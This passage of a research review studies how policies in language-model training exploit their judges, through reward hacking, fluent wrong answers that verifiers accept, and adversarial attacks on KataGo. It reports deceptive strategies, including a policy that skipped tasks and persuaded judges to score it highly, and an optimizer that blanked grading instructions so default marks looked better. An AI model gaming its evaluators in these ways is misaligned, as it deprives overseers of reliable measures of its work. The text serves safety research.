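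The repair also worked as a reward during training. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Training with the new reward no longer made errors more convincing, but it didn't improve the policy's accuracy.

The experiment's conditions favoured the repair, because the judge could solve 93% of the problems while the policy could solve only 20% with its reasoning suppressed. On the programming problems, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Part of the benefit may also come from extra reasoning, since the ordinary judge in the Gemma experiment could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved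 the problem first could write 2,048.

The bound can also weaken as the policy improves, because v covers only the problems that the policy gets wrong. Suppose the policy learns to solve everything except the 7% of problems that the judge also gets wrong. The judge's accuracy on those problems is then zero, so the bound allows it to accept every wrong answer. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, so it doesn't yet apply to essays or advice.

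### Which errors a meaning requirement can prevent

Requiring outputs to make sense can remove the high-scoring gibberish that a direct attack on a reward model finds. It may also help in long reinforcement learning runs that have drifted far from the original policy. It probably matters much less for best-of-n sampling, because a competent language model writes plausible mistakes far more often than gibberish.

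Developers would also have to check for meaning automatically, and research on text classifiers shows that such checks can differ badly from human judgments. Even a perfect check would pass the wrong answers in Zhou's experiments, since they were clear, well organized and about the right problem. To reject them, a judge needs evidence of whether an answer is correct, such as a solution the judge has worked out itself, a program's tests or the text the question is about.

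## Whether ordinary training searches hard enough to find the failures

Critics of the comparison argue that ordinary training is a weaker search than an attack on a classifier. If so, training may never find many of a judge's errors. How many it finds depends on the method, because common methods differ greatly in how rare an error they can find.

### What each search can reach

If the policy writes a single output and the judge accepts or rejects it, there is no search. The judge's errors appear at their ordinary rate, which a test on held-out outputs can measure well.

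Best-of-n reaches rarer errors. If a share q of the policy's outputs contain a certain error, the chance that n independent samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

This formula gives the 63% mentioned earlier for q = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, but only 0.1% for the same n if the error occurs once in a million outputs. A 95% chance of sampling the error at least once takes about 3/q samples, so an error that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The judge must also score the error above all the other samples, or best-of-n will not select it. The formula assumes that q is the same for every prompt. If an average of 1/1,000 comes from one prompt in a thousand on which the policy always makes the error, extra samples won't produce it on the other prompts.

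Reinforcement learning usually draws only a few outputs per prompt, but a rewarded exploit becomes more common from one batch to the next. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an exploit, and training doubles its frequency every 20 steps. The exploit would appear in nearly every output after about 270 steps. Best-of-n sampling would need 10,000 samples per prompt for a 63% chance of finding it. But with 256 outputs per training step, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear only about once in 3,900 steps, too rarely for training to reinforce it.

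Gradient descent on the input, the usual attack on image classifiers, doesn't need a policy, so it can reach strings that no policy would write. One example is the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found could outscore good answers. Text is harder to search this way than images, but gradient descent is still by far the best of the four methods at finding improbable inputs. It is less suited to finding fluent mistakes because nothing keeps the text meaningful.

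| Search | What it learns from the judge | Errors it is likely to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | Nothing | Errors common in ordinary outputs |
| Best-of-n | n scores per prompt | Errors with a frequency of about 1/n or more |
| Reinforcement learning from scores | One score per output, over many rounds | Errors the policy makes often enough for training to reinforce, and others it can reach from them in small rewarded steps |
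| Gradient descent on the input | How the score responds to each part of the text | Errors on almost any text, including text that no policy would write |

### KL divergence as a limit on the search

KL divergence is the nearest counterpart of the perturbation bound on images. For an optimized policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is the average of

log(π(o)/π₀(o))

over outputs o drawn from π. An output that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the average. By the formula given earlier, best-of-n reaches at most 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

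The bound of 8/255 is useful because it almost always keeps the correct label the same. A limit on KL divergence restricts how improbable an output may become, but not how wrong it may be. If a policy makes a mistake in 10% of its outputs, training it to make that mistake every time takes only 2.3 nats. Training it to always give a brilliant answer that it now gives once in a million times takes 13.8 nats. A limit of 5 nats would therefore let the policy make the mistake every time, but not give the brilliant answer every time.

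The same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of search. Best-of-1,000 sampling can raise the frequency of a one-in-a-million output to 0.1% at most, while a policy trained to produce that output could do so about 48% of the time at the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats. KL divergence is also averaged over prompts, so a policy with an average of 0.1 nats might have moved 10 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest.

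Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the KL limit can fail completely when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that outputs overrated by s points have probability e^(−√s). Outputs overrated by a million points then have probability e^(−1,000), so best-of-n would almost certainly never find one. But a policy that writes such an output once in 10,000 times has a KL divergence of only about 0.1 nats, and its average score is 100 points higher, even though the other 9,999 outputs are no better. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty can lead to ever higher true quality. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring inputs to several reward models and found results consistent with light tails, but they warned that future sources of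 reward might be different.

Reinforcement learning can also move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling can in practice. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that policies fooled one judge at 5.0–7.3 nats from their starting point and another at 13.5–15.8. Best-of-n would need about two million samples per prompt to reach 13.5 nats.

### Measurements of over-optimization

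Researchers had often seen optimization against a reward model go too far before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. The gold reward model that stood in for people had 6 billion parameters and compared 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons, then optimized policies against them. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve that Kim and colleagues later fitted, d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning it followed

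d × (α − β × log d),

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a lower β, so policies could optimize against them for longer before the gold score fell.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike at equal scores from the trained reward model, and concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimize. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence. It acted much like stopping training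 early, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which the true quality of outputs is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In the simplest case, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, optimization can raise average quality by at most

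σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M))),

where K is the limit on KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of 2M random outputs is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. The data contain no information about any other outputs, so a wider search can't use them to find better ones.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score rose almost exactly in line with √log M. If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. To make use of twice as much KL divergence, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of fixed samples, not reinforcement learning.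 *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes a related theoretical result, that best-of-n over-optimizes at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed.

Gao and colleagues' method depends on a gold model that optimization can't fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language-model judges, with a much larger language model supplying the gold scores. Policies exploited every judge that gave its score without reasoning first. Larger judges only delayed the exploitation, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

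When the judges did reason first, the gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The improvement was illusory, because a policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to write outputs that fooled the judge it was training against, the gold judge (about 120 billion parameters), and the model that grades a public benchmark. Developers who stopped after 500 steps would have missed this, and those who relied on the gold scores would have mistaken it for success. The result shows that a policy doesn't have to be stronger than a judge to find the judge's errors, if training lasts long enough.

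### Verifiers tested before and during training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' accuracy on a fixed test with how robust they were when used to train a policy. The judges were verifiers, which check whether the policy's answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. Programs with hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but in these tests they rejected about 14% of correct ones. For example, a program rejected "45°" because the known answer was written as π/4. Huang and colleagues therefore added a learned verifier to recheck the answers that the program rejected.

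The initial verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with no special training for the task. On answers that the program had not accepted, the model's precision was 0.68, meaning that 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Its recall was 0.49, meaning that it accepted 49% of the correct answers. Fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of good verification raised precision to 0.73 and recall to 0.62.

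They then used each verifier to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o served as an oracle and labelled the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a separate set of examples.

With the untuned verifier, the reward stayed close to the oracle's throughout training. The policy's best average on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 when the program was the only judge. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while the oracle's fell steeply. The policy had learned to give meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, and its accuracy collapsed. Its best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6.

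The same thing happened on other data. On a second set of mathematics problems, the fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from the oracle's at about step 400, and the policy's best score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the program alone. On general science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy scored 35.9, compared with 41.4.

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of fixed answers that contained no solution. The table gives the range for six representative kinds.

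| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Probes accepted | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.49 | 5–26% | Stayed close to the oracle's |
| Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.62 | 11–35% | Parted from the oracle's after about 450 iterations |
| Discriminative, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0–1% | Stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's |

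The discriminative verifier gives a verdict directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning creates more opportunity for an exploit to influence the verdict. But the discriminative verifier was also larger and trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much the direct verdict helped.

A developer could not have used either test to predict which of the two smaller verifiers would survive training. The fine-tuned verifier, which failed, had better precision and recall. Averaged across the six kinds of probe, the untuned verifier was fooled 18% of the time and the fine-tuned one 22%, a small difference given how differently they fared in training. The untuned verifier's result is the best evidence here that training is a weak search. The policy produced about 3.7 million outputs in the first 450 iterations, with no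 KL penalty, and still didn't exploit errors that a person could find in minutes.

### How often a policy produces an exploit

Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the untuned verifier. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore defined an exploit's exposure as

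exposure = N × q × FPR,

where N is the number of outputs per training step, q is the share of the starting policy's outputs that contain the exploit, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is the number of times per step that the exploit would earn a reward at the start of training.

Their policy had 1.5 billion parameters, and only 19 of its 174,760 sampled outputs contained any of 14 known exploits. With 256 outputs per step, even a judge that accepted every exploit would reward one only about eight times in 300 steps. In three control runs of that length, the policy did not exploit even the most vulnerable judge.

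To see what would happen if exploits were more common, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on data that included a small share of each exploit, then trained it against seven judges. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems. The exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often did so in only six. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. The exploits that did take hold had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time they needed.

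None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even though some exploits had high exposure. Training reinforces outputs that score above the average for the same problem, so an accepted exploit is reinforced less when most other outputs also earn a reward. An accepted exploit had about two-fifths as much effect on the policy on easy problems as on hard ones.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison, training the same starting policies against both smaller verifiers. The policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the untuned verifier in one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two important exploits on 63% and 61% of problems, while the untuned one accepted them on 13% and 37%. A small policy could still exploit the untuned verifier if it produced the right exploit often enough at the start of training.

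Exposure predicts which exploit the policy learns first, but not what happens afterwards. In several runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. Some of these replacements had exposures as low as 0.9 before training, so an error that looks too rare to matter can still become the main exploit once another has changed the policy.

### How much protection weak search gives

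Weak search completely protected the judges in Lyu and colleagues' control runs, but those runs were small by industry standards. If an exploit needs about 500 rewards to take hold, rewarded exploits must make up 0.65% of the 76,800 outputs in such a run. In a run of 3.7 million outputs, 0.014% would be enough. This is a rough guide because larger runs often use larger batches, in which each output has less influence on the policy. But the protection clearly shrinks as training gets longer, so a judge that survives a short trial may still fail in a long run.

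Protection is also weaker when the policy can rarely get a reward by solving the problem correctly. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) reports that policies trained with reinforcement learning alone got near-perfect scores from reward models that grade reasoning step by step, while their accuracy on difficult competition problems stayed below 4%.

Faults in the software around a judge may be even easier to find. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's grading instructions and kept the version whose marks were closest to reference marks. One rewrite replaced the instructions with a placeholder, so the judge stopped giving marks and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system kept the change.

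Weak search therefore protects a judge mainly against exploits that the starting policy almost never produces and can't reach through small rewarded steps. It does little against plausible mistakes like those in Zhou's experiments, which policies make very often.

### Whether stronger policies find more errors

The direct evidence on stronger policies is old and limited. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but it didn't exploit the reward model more. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models couldn't do.

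A more capable policy could be either more or less likely to find exploits. It solves more problems, which leaves fewer on which only an exploit earns a reward. It probably also writes less of the nonsense that fooled Huang and colleagues' verifier. But its wrong answers are likely to be more convincing, and it may be able to work out what the judge rewards. That could make exploits with several parts much more likely. Chance alone would produce the ten-part example once in 10 billion outputs, but a policy that understood why such an exploit works might write it once in a thousand, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

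To measure the effect of ability, researchers could train policies of several sizes from one model family against the same fixed judge, without adding exploits to any policy's training data. The gold labels should come from experts or an exact program, since Liu and colleagues' policy also fooled a learned gold judge. Each policy should get problems matched to its ability, so that all the policies solve about the same share. Otherwise, the stronger policies would find their problems easier, which could hide any greater ability to exploit the judge.

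Before training, the researchers would sample each policy's outputs, calculate the exposure of every error they found and record which one they expected the policy to exploit first. They would then apply best-of-n, reinforcement learning and gradient descent on the input to the same judge and count the errors they found with each method. The training runs should last well over 1,000 steps, given how late the exploits appeared in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They would also need many repetitions, because if none of three runs leads to exploitation, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. If none of 30 runs did, the upper bound would be below 10%.

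If stronger policies exploited the judge sooner, and their higher exposure to its errors before training explained the difference, developers could anticipate the problem by sampling from each new policy before training it. If stronger policies instead exploited errors that never appeared in those samples, this check would give false reassurance. If they found no more errors than weaker policies did, even though gradient descent found many, adversarial accuracy would be a poor guide to how that judge performs in training.

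## Whether more capable judges are harder to fool

Judges are improving along with policies, and AI safety researchers have often assumed that adversarial failures would disappear by themselves as models became more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* explains why. If a 3% change in brightness can make a classifier mistake a frog for a ship, the classifier has presumably not learned what frogs look like. A system that recognizes frogs as well as people do should then be about as hard to fool as people are. Capability does sometimes help. For example, image classifiers become more robust if they first train on a large general dataset. FAR.AI found the hope plausible but noted that one program far better than any human at its task was still easy to exploit.

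### The Go program KataGo

The program KataGo plays the board game Go much better than the best human players. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations. The network therefore acts as a judge of board positions. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

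In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The opponent started from a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman setting.

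The opponent plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the opponent then captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

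More search helped KataGo, but only slowly. The opponent still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move. Increasing search to ten million visits, about 2,400 times the original amount, lowered the opponent's win rate only from 97% to 72%, and at that level each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's developer then started a small share of training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original opponent stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, as well as nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo to resist it. New opponents beat every version of KataGo tested.

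| Defended program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Not given here |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The opponent that won 91% of games used a new trick, while the other three used variations on the ring. People can deal with all these variations about equally easily, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a nearly superhuman program with a different network design, a vision transformer, that was still vulnerable to the original attack. Finding new attacks against the defended versions of KataGo did take more training compute than attacking an undefended one, according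 to *Beyond the Board*.

These results show that superhuman performance at a task does not guarantee robustness at it. They also show that reinforcement learning can find serious errors without gradients from the system it attacks. But KataGo learned by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this rarely led it to explore the positions where it fails. A language-model judge has learned from much more varied material, so it may not have such basic blind spots.

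### Model size in text and image classifiers

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to append to a text. On film reviews, the attack overturned almost 100% of the smallest model's correct labels, but less than 20% for a model with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a simple task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

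Two of the tasks used people's preferences between chatbot replies, much as a reward model does. Among the newer models in the study, larger ones seemed somewhat more robust when judging harmlessness, but not clearly so when judging helpfulness. Even without an attack, these judges were only about 60–70% accurate.

Model size mattered more when Howe and colleagues also used adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same robustness, although each training round took more compute. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker's advantage grew at every model size, but it grew less against larger models. If that trend continues, a large enough model could take more compute to attack than to defend.

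In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect of size in 36 image models. They altered photographs by shifting the colours, covering parts with geometric patterns or adding objects, among other changes, and measured how often a model mislabelled images it had originally labelled correctly. On average, this failure rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for models with ten times as many parameters, and 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data. Since large models usually train on more data, the researchers also separated the two effects and found a reduction of 12.5 points from size and 0.5 from data.

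However, the study measures how well models handle unfamiliar images, because these changes were fixed in advance or random, not searched for to fool each particular model. Howe and colleagues ran a separate search against each model and found much less consistent gains from size.

### Giving a model longer to reason

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, early 2025) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one task, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The more the model reasoned, the less often most attacks succeeded, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

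In another experiment, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one setting also transferred less well to settings with more reasoning. Their success rate fell from 36% at the lowest setting to 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues compare their models to judges in a legal system, who apply a clear law more reliably when they have time to think but can't fix an unclear one. By the same logic, longer thought should help a language-model judge more with checking a calculation than with deciding whether an essay is good. But the evidence for language-model judges is indirect, because most of these attacks tried to make a model disobey instructions, while a policy in training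 would have to fool the judge by making a wrong answer look right.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in open models. When QwQ-32B reasoned for 16,000 tokens instead of 100, it ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from 35%. Its resistance to attempts to extract secret text rose from about 60% to 80%. Harmful requests, which are often ambiguous, were again an exception, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

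Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to write something the attacker wants. When Wu and colleagues counted such text in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This matters less for judges that can't use tools while they reason, because a policy in training usually receives only the judge's score.

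Extra reasoning helped much less against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested the version of o1 that accepts images. Images altered to fool a different model also fooled o1 46% of the time, and the maximum amount of reasoning only lowered this to 39%. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that reasoning about an altered input helps only if the model can make sense of it.

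The researchers tested this with three vision-language models that had undergone no, moderate or extensive adversarial training. An attacker changed each image to make the model write a chosen sentence. They measured how unlikely the model still was to write that sentence after 300 steps of the attack, so a higher figure means a more robust model. Instructing the most robust model to ignore any text in the image raised the figure from 12.4 to 21.1. The same instruction barely helped the moderately trained model, which went from 7.0 to 7.2, and the attack succeeded completely on the model with no adversarial training.

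In another test, a model with about 20 billion parameters gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues made its image processing more robust. So longer reasoning can increase robustness that a model already has, but may not create it. If a judge misreads an output, its reasoning will start from that misreading, however careful it is.

### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) directly tested whether better judges are harder to fool during training. Two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on GSM8K math problems. The eight judges were language models from several families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the known answer. The reward depended on how much more probable the judge found "Yes" than "No" when asked whether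 the final answer was correct.

Before training, Wang measured how well each judge separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Wang also set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of the starting policy's correct answers, and kept it fixed during training.

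| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy before → at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama, 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
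| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 61% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Llama, 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 61% → 44% |

The policies exploited every judge, but they exploited the better ones less. Wang defined the depth of exploitation as the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. For the 0.5B policy, the depth was 0.98 with the 1.5B Qwen judge and 0.37 with the 7B one. Across the twelve pairs, the rank correlation between depth and AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, larger judges were exploited less, though only slightly less in OLMo-2. Size did not predict depth well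 across families, since depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Even the strongest judge was unreliable after training. The 7B Qwen judge accepted 58% of the 0.5B policy's answers to held-out problems, but only 33% of the answers were correct, so at least 43% of the accepted answers were wrong. This judge also accepted an answer from the larger policy that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

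No pair's mean accuracy on the 200 held-out problems rose by more than 0.04 at any point in training. Accuracy on the outputs sampled during training did rise in eleven pairs, which could have misled a developer. In the four pairs Wang checked, most of this rise came from the policy giving its most likely answers more consistently, and those answers were hardly more accurate than before.

Wang repeated the training with gold labels as the reward to test whether the judges had kept the policies from improving. The 1.5B policy's held-out accuracy rose by 0.054, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so the judges had probably prevented an improvement. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, and the interval included zero. The judges' errors may therefore have had little to do with its lack of progress, although the judges' false-positive rates still rose sharply when it trained against them.

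A competing idea is that the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's matters more than the judge's ability alone. Wang compared the 0.5B policy under the 3B Qwen judge with the 1.5B policy under the 7B one. The 3B judge had the larger advantage over its policy, so by this idea it should have taken at least as long to exploit. Instead, it was exploited about three times as fast, and more deeply. This counts against the idea, though twelve pairs were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did.

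The experiment used one task, two to four runs per pair and no KL penalty. The judges gave verdicts without written reasoning and had no special training in grading. The lack of training matters because Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the untuned one and still failed during training. The runs were also short, with each policy producing only 9,600 outputs in 150 steps, so the better judges might have failed more badly in a longer run.

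### Reasoning judges in longer training

Liu and colleagues compared judges with and without written reasoning, training policies for up to 1,200 steps. Their gold judge scored outputs from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same scores. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then received reinforcement learning. Others received only reinforcement learning.

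The judges looked similar before anyone used them to train a policy. The table gives their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Fell in a similar way |
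| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | Became very high |

The 4B judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the much larger 14B judge did, but policies trained with the 4B judge scored far better with the gold judge. Judges with nearly equal agreement on a fixed test could therefore differ greatly as training rewards. More reasoning helped. The 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score, and versions trained to write about 200 or 43 tokens produced worse policies.

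The high scores came from the deceptive outputs. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that its output deserved a high score. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected used this strategy. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The policy also fooled the judge in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses a different language model to compare each output with one from a baseline system. On creative writing, the policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above several leading models of 2025, but it scored only 39% on the benchmark's difficult general questions. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 86% on those questions and 91% on creative writing, again by deceptive means.

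A likely explanation is that the judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning also learned its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one of them could also fool the gold judge. Policies trained against the other judges learned exploits that the gold judge could recognize. If so, the reasoning judges were no harder to fool, but their errors were harder for the gold judge to detect, and only people reading the outputs noticed them.

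### Fewer errors or different errors

These results support two views of more capable judges. In the first, they have a lower error rate even when a policy searches for their errors. In the second, they avoid the errors a weaker judge would have made, but a new search finds other errors about as easily.

Wang's grid is the best evidence that the error rate falls for more capable judges. Each policy trained directly against its judge, so the better judges' results were not just due to facing exploits meant for another model. The better judges seem to have made fewer errors of the same kinds. Simple arithmetic slips accounted for 10 of 40 sampled wrong answers that the 1.5B Qwen judge accepted, 12 of 40 for the 3B judge and 9 of 40 for the 7B judge.

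The best evidence that new errors replace old ones comes from Go. Extra training almost completely stopped the original opponent from beating the program KataGo, but retraining the opponent raised its win rate against the same version of KataGo to 47%. Testing only the original opponent would have suggested that the problem was solved. In Zaremba and colleagues' transfer test, the attackers likewise didn't adapt their prompts to each setting, so the gain from reasoning may be smaller against attackers who do.

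Wang's study also hints that errors that fool stronger judges are more likely to fool other judges. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges sometimes did. This evidence is weak because some of the answers from the 7B runs were correct. But it fits Liu and colleagues' results, and Zhou's finding that errors learned from a small judge also fooled larger ones.

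More capable judges probably make fewer errors under search, but the improvement is much smaller than tests on ordinary outputs suggest. In Wang's experiment, moving from the 1.5B to the 7B Qwen judge cut the 0.5B policy's false-positive rate by about two-thirds before training and by about half after it. The remaining errors also seem harder for other judges to catch, so a better judge could make exploitation rarer but harder to notice.

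### A test with frontier-scale judges

To decide between the two views, researchers could take several judges from one model family, ranging from small to frontier scale, and train a separate group of policies against each. They would set each judge's threshold to accept the same share of correct outputs, then measure its false-positive rate on the wrong outputs from every group. They could then compare each judge's rate on outputs optimized against it with its rates on outputs optimized against weaker judges.

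Suppose a small judge accepts 90% of the wrong outputs from policies trained against it, and the frontier judge accepts 20% of those same outputs. If the frontier judge also accepts only about 20% of the wrong outputs from policies trained against it directly, its greater capability has removed most of the exploitable errors. If it accepts 90% of them, it was only resistant to exploits developed against the weaker judge.

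The runs would need to continue until the false-positive rates stopped rising. A judge with fewer exploitable errors will level off at a lower rate than a weaker judge, whereas one that only delays exploitation will eventually reach the same rate. Liu and colleagues found that larger judges without reasoning mostly delayed exploitation. Wang's better judges had lower rates after 150 steps, but that is too early to tell whether the difference would have lasted.

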